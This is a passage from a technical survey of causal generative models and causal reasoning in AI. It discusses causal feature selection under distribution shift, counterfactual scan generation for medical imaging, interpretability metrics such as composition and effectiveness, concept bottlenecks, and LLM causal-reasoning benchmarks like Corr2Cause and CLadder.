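where x is the causal feature, r is a list of features they call non-causal, and the noise has variance 1. In training, s is 1. When s was also 1 in testing, the model with all the features did better. When s was −1, the model that used only x did better.

The equation also implies that, if x and r are independent with mean zero, leaving out the features in r lowers the expected squared error only when they lose more than half of their influence. Let V be the variance of bᵀr. The model with all the features has an expected squared error of 1 + (1 − s)²V, and the model with x alone has an error of 1 + s²V, which is smaller only when s is below one half. In an SCM, this equation would make r a cause of y, so the simulation demonstrates the value of leaving out an unstable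 feature, whether or not it is a cause.

Reddy and colleagues attribute the result to hidden common causes that differ from place to place. For instance, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. Suppose Y = X + 3U, where U is a hidden factor that is constant within each state. In state A, U is 2 and X averages 0, so Y averages 6. In state B, U is 0 and X averages 3, so Y averages 3. Raising X by 1 raises Y by 1 in both states, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards if X varies little within each state. In a simulation of this kind, IRM failed in the same way as ordinary regression. Adding a feature that carries information about U improved the predictions, even though it had no effect on Y.

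This account fits some of Nastl and Hardt's findings. When they removed features one at a time, accuracy in predicting income in new regions fell significantly without the survey year or employer health insurance. They had classed neither as a cause, but both carry information about economic conditions. The direct evidence for hidden common causes in these data sets is weaker. Reddy and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest candidates, and they estimated how much information the domain adds about the outcome once the features are known. Their estimate is about 2 for seven of the eight tasks, which is too high because a yes-or-no outcome can carry at most 1 bit.

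Nastl and Hardt's practical conclusion still holds despite the reply. Someone who uses only the known causes of an outcome will probably lose accuracy, because real lists of causes are incomplete. As they acknowledge, their study doesn't refute the theorem. The reply identifies a kind of shift that would favour causal features, but it gives no example among the 16 tasks where such a shift made them predict better. A developer who wanted to keep only the stable features would need data from several domains to find them, but wouldn't need a causal graph.

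Shifts caused by a deliberate change in policy or procedure may be different. Nastl and Hardt mention hospitals that sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment made them less likely to die than other patients. A model trained on these records would associate asthma with a lower risk of death, and would be dangerous if a hospital used it to decide whom to treat. In *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, Pichler and Hartig (2023) simulated a similar change, from an observational study of lung cancer to a randomised trial. Models with causally selected features predicted worse than models with all the features within the observational study, but better in the trial.

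Causal information may also be more useful for guiding the construction of features than for excluding them. *CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal structure in this way, without strictly ruling out any feature. On census data, the resulting models kept 91.4–95.2% of their original performance when they were moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. A method that builds features from correlations did worse than using the raw features in two of the three shifts. However, the share of performance retained can make a weak model look good, as the hospital mortality task showed.

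None of these tabular studies trained a causal generative model, but they are relevant because a developer who builds one from a hand-drawn graph has the same problem of missing causes. The generator will apply whatever relations it learns as if they were fixed mechanisms.

### The same scan from another machine

Differences between scanners can change an image more than subtle signs of disease do. In *Counterfactual contrastive learning*, Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) used a causal generator to make a classifier less sensitive to these scanner differences. The generator, the hierarchical VAE described earlier, takes a real scan and produces a version showing how it might have looked if another machine had scanned the same patient. They extended the work later that year in *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*.

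These pairs of images are used in *contrastive learning*, which trains an encoder without labels. In a standard version called SimCLR, the computer alters each image twice at random, for example by cropping it or changing its brightness, and the encoder learns to give the two versions similar features. For versions i and j of one image, the loss is

−log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/τ) ],

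where z stands for the features, sim is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, k runs over all the other images in the batch, and τ is a constant. The loss falls when the two versions become more alike and when different images become less alike. Roschewitz and colleagues' method, CF-SimCLR, pairs each real scan with its counterfactual from a randomly chosen scanner and then applies the usual alterations to both. The encoder therefore learns to ignore whatever differs between the machines.

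The encoders were trained on two public collections. PadChest provided 64,989 chest X-rays from two scanners in Spain, and EMBED provided 223,086 mammograms from five scanners in the United States, about 90% of them from a single scanner model. The tasks were to detect pneumonia and to grade breast density. Further tests used images from a sixth mammography scanner, chest X-rays from two other collections, and mammograms from Vietnam.

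The most informative baseline is SimCLR+, which trains on the same real and generated images as CF-SimCLR but treats them as unrelated. CF-SimCLR did better than SimCLR+ in nearly all tests, so its advantage comes from pairing real images with generated ones and not just from having more images. The next table gives CF-SimCLR's gains over plain SimCLR when the encoder is fixed and only a small classifier on top of it learns from labels. The measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, or an average of such probabilities for the four density grades.

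| Test scans | Labelled training scans | Gain in ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| PadChest, Imaging scanner | 3,249 | 2.5 points |
| PadChest, Phillips scanner | 3,249 | 0.6 points |
| EMBED, Clearview CSM scanner | 2,230 | 3 points |
| EMBED, Senographe Pristina scanner | 2,230 | 1.3 points |
| EMBED, Lorad Selenia scanner | 2,230 | 0.7 points |
| Mammograms from Vietnam | 560–1,121 | 4–6 points |

The gains were largest for scanners that were rare in training, and mostly vanished when tens of thousands of labels were available. A second contrastive method, DINO-v2, benefited similarly. With DINO-v2, pneumonia detection improved by 1.1 to 3.5 points in one outside collection but got slightly worse in another at two of the three label counts.

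These improvements are on real scans, which makes them better evidence of robustness than most experiments with causal generators provide. For the outside collections, the encoder had not been trained on images from the new scanners, but the classifier on top of it was trained on labelled scans from the same collection. The results therefore don't show how well a finished classifier would work at an unknown hospital.

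It is also unclear how much the causal structure helps. For mammograms, the causal graph has one arrow, from the scanner to the image, and for chest X-rays it adds only the patient's sex. Neither graph has arrows between causes, so changing the scanner affects only the image. An image-translation network that converts scans from one machine's style to another's might do equally well, but Roschewitz and colleagues did not test one. Their experiments do support matching each scan with a version of itself that differs only in the scanner.

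### Judging a scan that nobody took

Roschewitz and colleagues had no second scan of the same patient to compare with the generated one, so they checked whether the generated images fooled a classifier trained to recognise scanners and whether reversing the change restored the original. They tried three versions of the mammogram generator, which fooled the classifier 49%, 77% and 96% of the time. Even the weakest version produced encoders that matched or beat plain SimCLR. Moving from the 77% version to the 96% version raised ROC-AUC on the rarest scanner by 0.5 to 4 points, but made no real difference on some others. All three versions passed the reversal test almost perfectly, so that test could not identify the weakest one.

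Neither check shows that a generated image preserves the signs of disease. Suppose one clinic has a particular scanner and also treats more women with dense breasts. The generator is given only the scanner label, so it may learn to make the tissue denser whenever it imitates that scanner. A scanner classifier would still assign the image to that scanner, and the change could still be reversible. Because the encoder learns to ignore every difference between the images in a pair, it would become less sensitive to density, which the classifier needs to measure. The improvement in average accuracy suggests that this was not a serious problem here, but it could still have affected a particular scanner or group of patients.

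The choice of intervention matters in the same way. Roschewitz and colleagues also paired scans with counterfactuals of the opposite sex, to improve pneumonia detection in women. When few labels were available, ROC-AUC for women rose by 2 points on PadChest and 5 on CheXpert. On a third dataset, the gap between the sexes narrowed partly because accuracy for men fell slightly.

A generator's errors have more serious consequences when it supplies the test instead of the training data. Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, use generated scans to audit finished classifiers. For each chest X-ray they generate 16 versions, covering both sexes at eight ages from 20 to 90, and average the classifier's predictions:

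p̄_i = (1/M) · Σ_m g(x̃_i^(m)),

where x̃_i^(m) is the m-th version of scan i, g is the predicted probability of disease and M is the number of versions. They also measure the average loss over the versions, the loss on the worst version, and how often the decision flips when only age or sex has changed.

They tested the audit on classifiers that detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, using 5,180 test scans from CheXpert and 28,189 from MIMIC-CXR. They planted biases of increasing strength so that they would know what the audit should find. In one series, they added a constant to the predicted log-odds of disease for every woman. A constant of 2 would raise a predicted probability of 30% to 76%.

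| Constant added for women | Loss on real scans | Average loss over generated versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.444 | 0.594 |
| 0.5 | 0.445 | 0.724 |
| 1 | 0.443 | 0.771 |
| 2 | 0.502 | 0.919 |

The loss on real scans hardly changed until the bias was very large, while the loss on generated scans rose at each step. Across this series and two others, in which the training data were skewed by sex or age, the loss on real scans rose with the bias in 6.33 of 9 steps on average, and the loss on generated scans in 8.66. The loss on real scans is a weak baseline, though, because it pools men and women. A routine audit would compare false alarms between the sexes, and might also have caught the added constant.

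Generated scans could be especially useful for small groups. If only 100 of 5,000 test patients belong to a group, the average prediction for that group has a variance of σ²/100. If the generator adds little noise, generating a version of every patient as a member of the group reduces the variance to about σ²/5,000 and makes the standard error about seven times smaller. Ibrahim and colleagues' proof assumes that the generator's SCM is correct. If the SCM is wrong, the audit's estimate is more precise but biased.

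Even the unbiased classifier in the first row of the table has a much higher loss on generated scans than on real ones. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained a classifier without planted bias on CheXpert and tested it on MIMIC-CXR, changing age or sex flipped 14.3% of its decisions. The strongest planted age bias raised this only to 17.4%. The 14.3% may reflect a real sensitivity to age and sex, or errors in the generated images. The generator was also trained only on CheXpert, so the MIMIC-CXR scans differed from its training data too. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore recommend using the audit alongside tests on outside data, not instead of them.

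For scanners, researchers could check the generator more directly by imaging some volunteers on two machines on the same day. The volunteers' posture and breathing would differ between scans, but researchers could still see whether the generator changes anatomy that looks the same on both machines. They cannot make this check for a generated image of a 30-year-old patient's chest at age 90, or as the opposite sex.

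## Measurements of interpretability

When researchers call a causal generative model interpretable, they have usually measured either whether its latent variables match labelled concepts or whether changing a variable changes the image as intended. Komanduri and colleagues distinguish these two senses of interpretability, and neither measurement involves a person trying to understand the model.

### Disentanglement scores

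A disentanglement score measures how closely each latent variable corresponds to a single factor. One common score, the *mutual information gap*, finds the latent variable that carries the most information about a factor v, subtracts the information carried by the next best one, and divides by the factor's entropy H(v):

gap(v) = [ I(z_best; v) − I(z_next; v) ] / H(v)

The score is the average gap over all factors. It equals 1 if a different latent variable determines each factor and no other variable carries any information about that factor.

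The mutual information gap penalises models whose latent variables match related factors. For each factor, it takes the information provided by the most informative latent variable, subtracts that provided by the second most informative, and divides by the factor's entropy. The score is the average over factors. Suppose that half of the people in a set of portraits are smiling, half have an open mouth, and 90% have both attributes or neither. Each attribute has an entropy of 1 bit, and knowing one provides 0.53 bits about the other. A model with one latent variable for smiling and one for mouth opening represents both attributes exactly, but scores only 1 − 0.53 = 0.47. If the second variable instead holds the noise term for mouth opening, it records only whether the two attributes differ. This noise is independent of each attribute on its own, so the gaps are 1 for smiling and 0.53 for mouth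 opening. The score rises to 0.77, although no latent variable now represents mouth opening.

An evaluator can avoid this by resampling the portraits so that the two attributes are independent. The correct model then scores 1, and the model with the noise term scores 0.5. Resampling works only if the data contain every combination of attributes, but some combinations involving moustaches can easily be missing.

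A high score also depends on which factors the evaluator has labelled. CausalDiffAE's 0.999 on the pendulum images shows that its latent variables correspond to the labels used to train them. *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) points out that people may be unable to interpret a disentangled representation.

### Composition, reversibility and effectiveness

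To measure control, an evaluator has to judge a counterfactual image without having the true one. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, treat the model as a function f that takes an image x, its present attributes pa and the new attributes pa*, and returns a new image. They turn three properties of counterfactuals into tests:

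- *Composition*: changing nothing leaves the image unchanged, so f(x, pa, pa) = x. The error is the distance between the two images, sometimes after several repetitions.
- *Reversibility*: undoing a change restores the image, so f(f(x, pa, pa*), pa*, pa) = x. This holds only if the true mechanism is invertible.
- *Effectiveness*: the new image has the intended attributes, so Pa(f(x, pa, pa*)) = pa*, where Pa reads the attributes off an image. In practice, Pa is usually a trained classifier or regressor.

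Monteiro and colleagues ran the tests on MNIST digits in random colours. The table shows the results for changing the digit while keeping its colour.

| Model | Composition error | Reversibility error | New digit recognised | Colour error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the original image | 0 | 0 | 10.5% | 1.4% |
| VAE without its encoder | 19.0 | 19.0 | 97.1% | 1.3% |
| Complete VAE | 6.0 | 7.7 | 98.7% | 1.3% |
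| GAN trained to preserve the image | 4.9 | 9.2 | 94.3% | 1.6% |

A model that returns its input unchanged gets perfect results on two of the three tests. A VAE without its encoder does well on the third by generating an unrelated digit of the requested kind. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) therefore calls the tests inconclusive unless one model is clearly better on all three.

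Composition and effectiveness often conflict. It is harder to make a face smile when the model retains more of the original. Monteiro and colleagues used a hierarchical VAE with 42 latent variables. When it recovered all 42 from the original photograph, the composition error for smiling was 3.7 and the F1 score for effectiveness (which combines precision and recall, with 1 being perfect) was 0.85. When it recovered only eight, F1 improved to 0.93 but the composition error rose to 20.9.

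The tests do detect some effects of spurious correlations. When each digit had its own range of colours in training, changing the digit also changed its colour, and the VAE's colour error rose from 1.3% to 10.7%. Resampling the training data reduced the error only to 6.4%, because many combinations of digit and colour never occurred. When 1% of the training digits had random colours, resampling reduced the error from 8.5% to 2.3%.

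Errors in the networks that predict the attributes also affect effectiveness scores. When Monteiro and colleagues trained such networks on digits with correlated colours, the networks' accuracy on real digits fell from 99.2% to 90.7%. The ranking of the generators hardly changed, so the scores are more reliable for comparing models than for judging how good any one model is.

### A comparison of model families

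*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) compared VAEs, hierarchical VAEs and GANs on altered MNIST digits, CelebA faces and ADNI brain scans. All the models received the causal graph and assumed no hidden common causes. The table shows selected results, and those for the faces use the larger of two graphs.

| Measurement | VAE | Hierarchical VAE | GAN |
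|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: composition error (LPIPS) | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.049 |
| Digits: accuracy after changing the digit | 77.5% | 97.2% | 45.1% |
| Faces: composition error (LPIPS) | 0.282 | 0.122 | 0.276 |
| Faces: F1 for age after setting age | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Faces: F1 for beard after setting beard | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Faces: FID | 59.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| Scans: composition error (LPIPS) | 0.306 | 0.101 | 0.268 |
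| Scans: error in ventricle volume after setting it | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Scans: F1 for slice number after setting it | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

The hierarchical VAE did best on most measurements, which Melistas and colleagues attribute to its several layers of latent variables. But even this model controlled faces poorly. Its F1 for beards was 0.44, which means that the beard in the generated face often does not match what the user set. The GAN had the best FID on faces, but it altered people's features and the background, so realism is a poor guide to whether a picture still shows the same person.

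The choice of distance measure can reverse the ranking of models. With the smaller face graph, the GAN had the lowest composition error when measured by pixel distance, at 115 compared with 129 for the hierarchical VAE. When measured by LPIPS, the hierarchical VAE had a lower error than the GAN, at 0.063 compared with 0.290, and this ranking matched what the researchers saw in the images.

Melistas and colleagues also gave the hierarchical VAE extra training on faces, because it initially did not use the attributes. In this training, classifiers checked whether its counterfactuals had the right attributes. Effectiveness is also measured with a classifier, so some of the model's advantage may come from training for the metric. The method did not scale to faces of 256 by 256 pixels, four times the width used in the benchmark.

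Later papers report large improvements. *Causal-Adapter* reduced the effectiveness error by up to 50% on ADNI, and reduced FID by 81% and the composition error in LPIPS by 86% on CelebA. These are its best results rather than averages, and its pretrained text-to-image generator could account for some of the gain in realism. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* also reports better results on the three tests for real images.

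In *The Causal Round Trip*, Wu and Wang (2025) address composition. They argue that ordinary diffusion models lose information when they infer the noise behind an image, and they replace the usual procedure with an exactly invertible one, which removes the reconstruction error by design.

Papers are difficult to compare because they omit different tests. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) defines all three tests much as Monteiro and colleagues do. Melistas and colleagues omit reversibility because some of their interventions cannot be undone. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* omits composition on the grounds that it is ill-defined for a model designed to exaggerate attributes.

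### Passing all three tests with the wrong answer

The thin seven from the earlier example has thickness 1.5 and brightness 99. In the true model, thickness affects brightness, so increasing the thickness by 2 raises the brightness to 241. A model with a perfect decoder but no arrow from thickness to brightness would draw the same seven with thickness 3.5 and brightness 99.

This model passes every test. It returns the original image when the thickness is unchanged, and also when the digit is thickened and then thinned again. The new image has exactly the requested attributes, because under the model's own graph the brightness should stay at 99. But the counterfactual's brightness is wrong by 142 levels. Effectiveness does not detect this error because it measures only whether the decoder follows the graph, which is itself wrong here.

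A test of realism might detect this error, since thick, dim digits are rare in the data. It would not detect the error of the rival model described earlier, which makes a slanted seven upright and wider when it thickens the stroke.

The digit is as thick as requested, so effectiveness is perfect. Composition and reversibility are also perfect, and the generated digits are as realistic as real ones because the rotation preserves the distribution of slant and width. Someone comparing the two pictures would conclude that a thicker stroke straightens the handwriting.

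Labelling the slant would expose this error, because the evaluator could then check that it stays the same. A *minimality* score, which is better for smaller changes, would also be worse for the rival model. But if thicker strokes really did straighten the handwriting, a model that wrongly left the slant unchanged would get the better minimality score.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues describe the three properties as necessary and sufficient for counterfactuals in any causal model. Answers that satisfy them are therefore the counterfactuals of some causal model, but not necessarily the one that produced the data. Because several models can fit the same data, Poinsot and colleagues consider it essential to establish identifiability before trusting a counterfactual.

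### Naming concepts without a causal graph

A *concept bottleneck* offers named variables without any arrows between them. Ismail and colleagues insert a layer into a VAE, GAN or diffusion model and train it to represent labelled concepts such as smiling or hair colour. For each concept i, the layer computes one vector for "present", w⁺, another for "absent", w⁻, and a probability ĉ that the concept is present. It passes on the mixture

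w_i = ĉ_i · w_i⁺ + (1 − ĉ_i) · w_i⁻.

To add a smile, the user raises the probability for smiling to 1. No list of concepts describes a face completely, so the layer also has an unlabelled vector for everything else. The training loss is the generator's usual loss plus two penalties, one for wrong concept probabilities and one that makes the unlabelled vector orthogonal to the concept vectors.

Ismail and colleagues measured *steerability* by generating 1,000 images without a concept, turning the concept on, and counting how often a classifier then detected it. The table compares the bottleneck with the best of the usual conditioning methods on CelebA.

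| Generator | 8 concepts, usual method | 8 concepts, bottleneck | 40 concepts, usual method | 40 concepts, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 9.2% | 25.6% | 2.9% | 23.1% |
| Diffusion model | 7.2% | 13.8% | 5.4% | 12.6% |
| VAE | 5.9% | 16.3% | 5.3% | 15.5% |

The bottleneck helped in every case and barely affected image quality, with FID scores within 0.2 of those of the ordinary generators, but turning a concept on still failed about three times out of four even in the best model. The usual methods also look surprisingly weak, given that a conditional VAE in Melistas and colleagues' benchmark reached an F1 of 0.90 for smiling on faces of the same resolution, although the two measures are not equivalent. According to *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025), existing bottleneck methods also scale poorly because they require expensive training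 from scratch. The paper instead adds the bottleneck to an already trained generator.

The named concepts account for only part of what the model does. Without the unlabelled vector, the GAN's steerability fell from 25.6% to 16.5% and its FID worsened to 44.1. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) likewise argues that known concepts alone cannot adequately model a generator's output.

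The unlabelled vector can also carry information about the named concepts, a problem known as *leakage*, which Ismail and colleagues acknowledge. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains that the orthogonality penalty is meant to keep the two kinds of information distinct, but orthogonal vectors can contain the same information. Suppose the vector for gender is (1, 0) for women and (−1, 0) for men, while the unlabelled vector is (0, 1) for women and (0, −1) for men. The two are always orthogonal, yet either one reveals the gender. If the decoder relied on the unlabelled vector, the user's changes to the named concept would not affect the output.

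Ismail and colleagues interpreted the concepts with the highest probabilities as the most important for an image. This does not follow from the formula for w_i, because a concept has almost no influence on the image if w⁺ and w⁻ are nearly equal, whatever its probability.

The debugging experiment is better evidence of interpretability. It compared a model trained on correct labels with one trained on random labels, and the second model's accuracy in predicting concepts never rose above chance. A developer can therefore use the layer to discover that a generator has failed to learn a concept. This useful check requires no causal graph, but without one, the model has no rule for what else should change when someone turns on the smile concept.

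### Reading causes off a finished generator

Bose, Monti and Grover (2022), in *Controllable Generative Modeling via Causal Reasoning*, look for causal relations in generators that somebody trained without a graph. Their method, CAGE, works as follows for a pair of attributes such as gender and moustache:

1. Train a classifier for each attribute on the latent codes of labelled images. If the classifier is linear, the direction at right angles to its boundary is the direction h in which the attribute changes fastest.
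2. Sample many latent codes z and move each one along the gender direction, to z + αh.
3. Measure the average change in the predicted presence of a moustache.
4. Repeat with the attributes exchanged, and compute τ = |effect of gender on moustache| − |effect of moustache on gender|.

If τ is positive, CAGE treats gender as the cause. Bose and colleagues emphasise that the result describes the generator, which may have learned relations that do not hold in the data. In StyleGAN2, a widely used face generator, they found that gender affects moustaches and age affects baldness. They also found that gender and smiling are independent in the generator, although they are correlated in the photographs.

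A model can learn the correct causal direction and still produce incorrect counterfactuals. CAGE found that thickness causes brightness in a flow trained on the altered digits, as it does in the data. But when the flow made a digit thinner, it lit up pixels in the background and kept the average brightness the same. Under the true equations, the thinner digit should have been dimmer.

The formulas also give a reason to doubt τ itself. With linear classifiers, moving a distance α along the gender direction changes the log-odds of a moustache by α · s · cos θ, where s is the steepness of the moustache classifier and θ is the angle between the two directions. The formula for the reverse effect has the same angle but uses the steepness of the gender classifier. Suppose α is 2, cos θ is 0.3, and the steepness is 5 for moustache and 2 for gender. If both probabilities start at 50%, the probability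 of a moustache rises to 95%, while the probability for gender in the reverse test rises to 77%. This gives τ = 0.45 − 0.27 = 0.18, so CAGE would identify gender as the cause only because the moustache classifier is steeper. Bose and colleagues also describe a version that classifies the finished images, and this calculation doesn't apply directly to it.

### Studies with people

Bose and colleagues asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to judge the realism of CAGE's pictures. They tested six pairs of attributes, with 300 judgements per pair in each of two conditions. In one condition, both pictures started from the same image, and CAGE changed the cause in one and the effect in the other. Workers preferred the picture with the changed cause in 1,262 of 1,800 judgements (70%). In the other condition, both pictures ended with the same attributes, such as a man without a moustache, and workers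 preferred the picture with the changed effect 69% of the time.

When both pictures started from the same image, workers preferred the edit that changed the cause in 281 of 300 judgements for age and baldness, but in only 156 for gender and baldness, which is close to chance. The study suggests that knowing the direction of an effect can help a developer choose the more realistic edit, but it does not test whether the workers understood the generator.

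*Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* also includes a study on Mechanical Turk, but the model it tests has named concepts and no causal graph.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared people's judgements of counterfactual explanations with automatic scores, such as sparsity (how few features change) and proximity (how close the counterfactual is to the original). Combining more scores did not predict the judgements better, and often predicted them worse. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) rejects proximity for explaining image classifiers, because many tiny changes spread over a picture can score well without telling the user anything. A readable explanation clearly changes one factor.

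None of these studies measures whether a causal graph helps people understand a generator. To test this directly, researchers could give two groups the same model, show one group the graph and the other only the variable names, and ask both to predict what will change when they raise the age variable. Comparing these predictions with the model's output would show which group predicted better. Researchers should also give some participants a wrong graph to see whether they notice.

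### From a named variable to an understandable model

Users can see from the labels on latent variables which variable to change, but the mechanisms and the decoder are still neural networks. Users have to make the change and look at the resulting image to find out what it does, as with any other generator.

The label may also be inaccurate. Suppose that a latent variable called "brain volume" equals the true volume plus 0.2 times a number that identifies the scanner, where the two quantities are independent and have variance 1. Its correlation with the true volume is 1/√1.04, or 0.98, which would be high enough to pass most evaluations. But a user who raises this variable may also make the scan look as if it came from a different scanner.

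Errors in the graph affect explanations more directly. Suppose someone uses the version of DEAR with the false arrow from youth to gender to test whether a classifier of job applicants' photographs depends on age. When the model makes a woman look older, it also makes her look like a man because of that arrow. If the classifier responds only to gender, its decision changes, and the explanation wrongly attributes the change to age.

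An explicit graph does make this mistake easier to find, because anyone can see that growing older does not change a person's gender. A wrong arrow between two brain regions would be much harder to notice, and a doctor who relied on the model to learn how those regions interact would have no independent way to recognise it.

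## Causal reasoning in large language, tabular and video models

Large language models have no built-in causal graph, yet they answer many causal questions correctly. They may be repeating causal statements from their training text, or they may have learned methods of causal inference that also work on unfamiliar problems. Only such methods would help when conditions change in ways that nobody has written about.

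### Repeating causal statements

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue for the first explanation in *Causal Parrots*. Their main example is that temperature falls as altitude rises. A researcher could try to infer this from measurements in many towns, or read it in an encyclopaedia. The causal hierarchy theorem limits what the measurements can show, but a model can still learn the answer from text that states it.

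"Causal Parrots" calls a structural causal model (SCM) a *meta SCM* if its observational data contain the answers to interventional questions about another SCM. For example, countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per person, probably because wealth increases both. A language model trained on text containing this explanation can correctly answer that eating more chocolate would not lead to more prizes, without data on either.

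Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the fact was in its training data and repeating it minimised the training error. To prove this, they would have to trace the causal facts in the training data and show that these were the best answers for the training objective. They consider both steps nearly infeasible, so they tested only how often models answer correctly.

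One test used chains such as "A causes B, B causes C. Does A cause C?", with up to ten variables and sometimes in shuffled order. GPT-3 answered 45% of the 20 questions correctly, less than the 75% it would have scored by always answering "yes". With a few worked examples in the prompt, it answered all 20 correctly. GPT-4 needed no examples, but Zečević and colleagues warn that it may have seen an earlier version of the questions in training.

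GPT-4 also answered all six questions about invented things such as "Quab" and "Blaong". This is a small sample, but remembered facts about these things cannot explain the answers. GPT-4 may well have learned from text how causal chains work and applied that knowledge to new names. This would go beyond the conjecture if a "fact" means a statement about particular variables.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

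Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that passive data need not be observational, because it can include the results of other people's experiments. A model trained only on passive data could therefore learn how to run experiments and use this knowledge once it can act.

They tested this with a network that learned by imitating an expert:

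1. Each episode has five variables, A to E, linked by a new random causal graph. The expert sets each variable once and observes what happens to the others.
2. The expert is then told which variable to maximise, and chooses the best intervention.
3. The network learns to predict the expert's actions. It takes no actions of its own during training.

In the training episodes, D never influenced E, even indirectly, though the two could be correlated through a common cause. In the test episodes, the strongest influence on E came from D or passed through it, and the network had to run its own experiments. For example, if setting D to 1 raises E by 2 and the other variables change E by at most 0.5, a network that had learned to use the results of its experiments would choose D, but memorising which variables affected E in training would never lead to that choice.

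The network earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched those of four simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value of E or relying on correlations. Merely observing the variables at test time was not enough. In a version with ten variables, where a cue marked five as relevant, the network experimented on the right five even when it had never seen that combination before.

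Lampinen and colleagues then gave a similar problem to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. Objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these features, which the model was not told, determined which object earned a reward. In the prompt's four solved examples, that feature was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could then discover by experiment that the third feature determined the reward in a new case, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

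These results refute the general claim that a passive learner cannot acquire methods for finding causes. They also fit the theorem that robust agents must learn causal models, since the graph changed in every episode and the network had to discover it to imitate well. They are weaker evidence about what models learn from ordinary web text, because the network trained only on near-perfect demonstrations, the graphs were small and had no cycles, and each variable had its own input.

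### From correlations to causes

Corr2Cause, which Jin, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), tests causal inference that doesn't depend on subject knowledge. Each problem describes the correlations among two to six variables named by letters, rules out hidden variables, and proposes a causal relation. The model must decide whether the relation follows.

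In Corr2Cause, a statement is valid only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the given correlations and independences. If A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other, C must be their common effect, A → C ← B, because any other arrangement of these links would make A and B correlated. If A and B are correlated but become independent once C is known, three graphs fit: A → C → B, A ← C ← B and A ← C → B. The statement "A directly causes C" is true only in the first, so it is not valid.

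About 15% of the test statements were valid, so always answering "no" would have been right about 85% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score for valid statements, on a scale from 0 to 100. Random guessing scored 20.4, GPT-4 scored 29.1, and the best of 17 models scored 33.4. These scores are now only of historical interest, but the experiments with further training are still instructive.

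| Model after training on Corr2Cause | Original test | Reworded | Letters reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.7 | 55.5 | 67.9 |
| GPT2-Large | 94.3 | 56.0 | 32.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | 92.0 | 56.4 | 53.9 |

Rewording changed only the phrasing of the causal relation in the question, and reversing the letters replaced A, B and C with Z, Y and X. Neither change affects the correct answer. The models had learned a lot about the test's phrasing and less about causal inference, much as the classifier in Colored MNIST learned colour instead of shape.

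### CLadder and its shortcuts

CLadder, also from 2023, covers all three of Pearl's levels. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), CLadder contains 10,000 causal graphs of yes-or-no variables. A program computes the correct answer to each question from the graph and its probabilities, and templates turn the problem into a short story.

A problem of this kind can require real causal reasoning. Suppose that half of all patients have a severe illness, and that doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Treatment raises the chance of recovery from 20% to 40% in severe cases and from 70% to 90% in mild ones. Only 50% of treated patients recover, compared with 60% of untreated patients, because the treated patients were sicker. Yet 65% of patients would recover if all were treated, compared with 45% if none were. Comparing treated with untreated patients therefore makes treatment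 look harmful, and correcting this error requires knowing that severity influences both treatment and recovery.

*Caliper* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 62% in the original CLadder evaluation. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 9,866 questions that they made with CLadder's generator. They also trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, using only surface features such as the first two probabilities in the text and the presence of words like "increase".

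| Model | All questions | Collider bias | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8% | 100% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 71.0% | 62.5% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 50.7% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 91.7% | 58.6% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5% | 69.7% | 93.4% |

The random forest does so well because the generated questions contain shortcuts. For most questions about the average effect of a treatment, comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease" gives the right answer, even when the text includes seven probabilities. For questions on collider bias (the misleading association created by selecting cases by a common effect), the answer depends only on whether the question is about one variable affecting another or not affecting it.

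Clarke and colleagues conclude that language models have most likely learned such shortcuts, because copies of CLadder have been online since 2023. When they removed the background and the causal graph from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they removed the probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to about zero.

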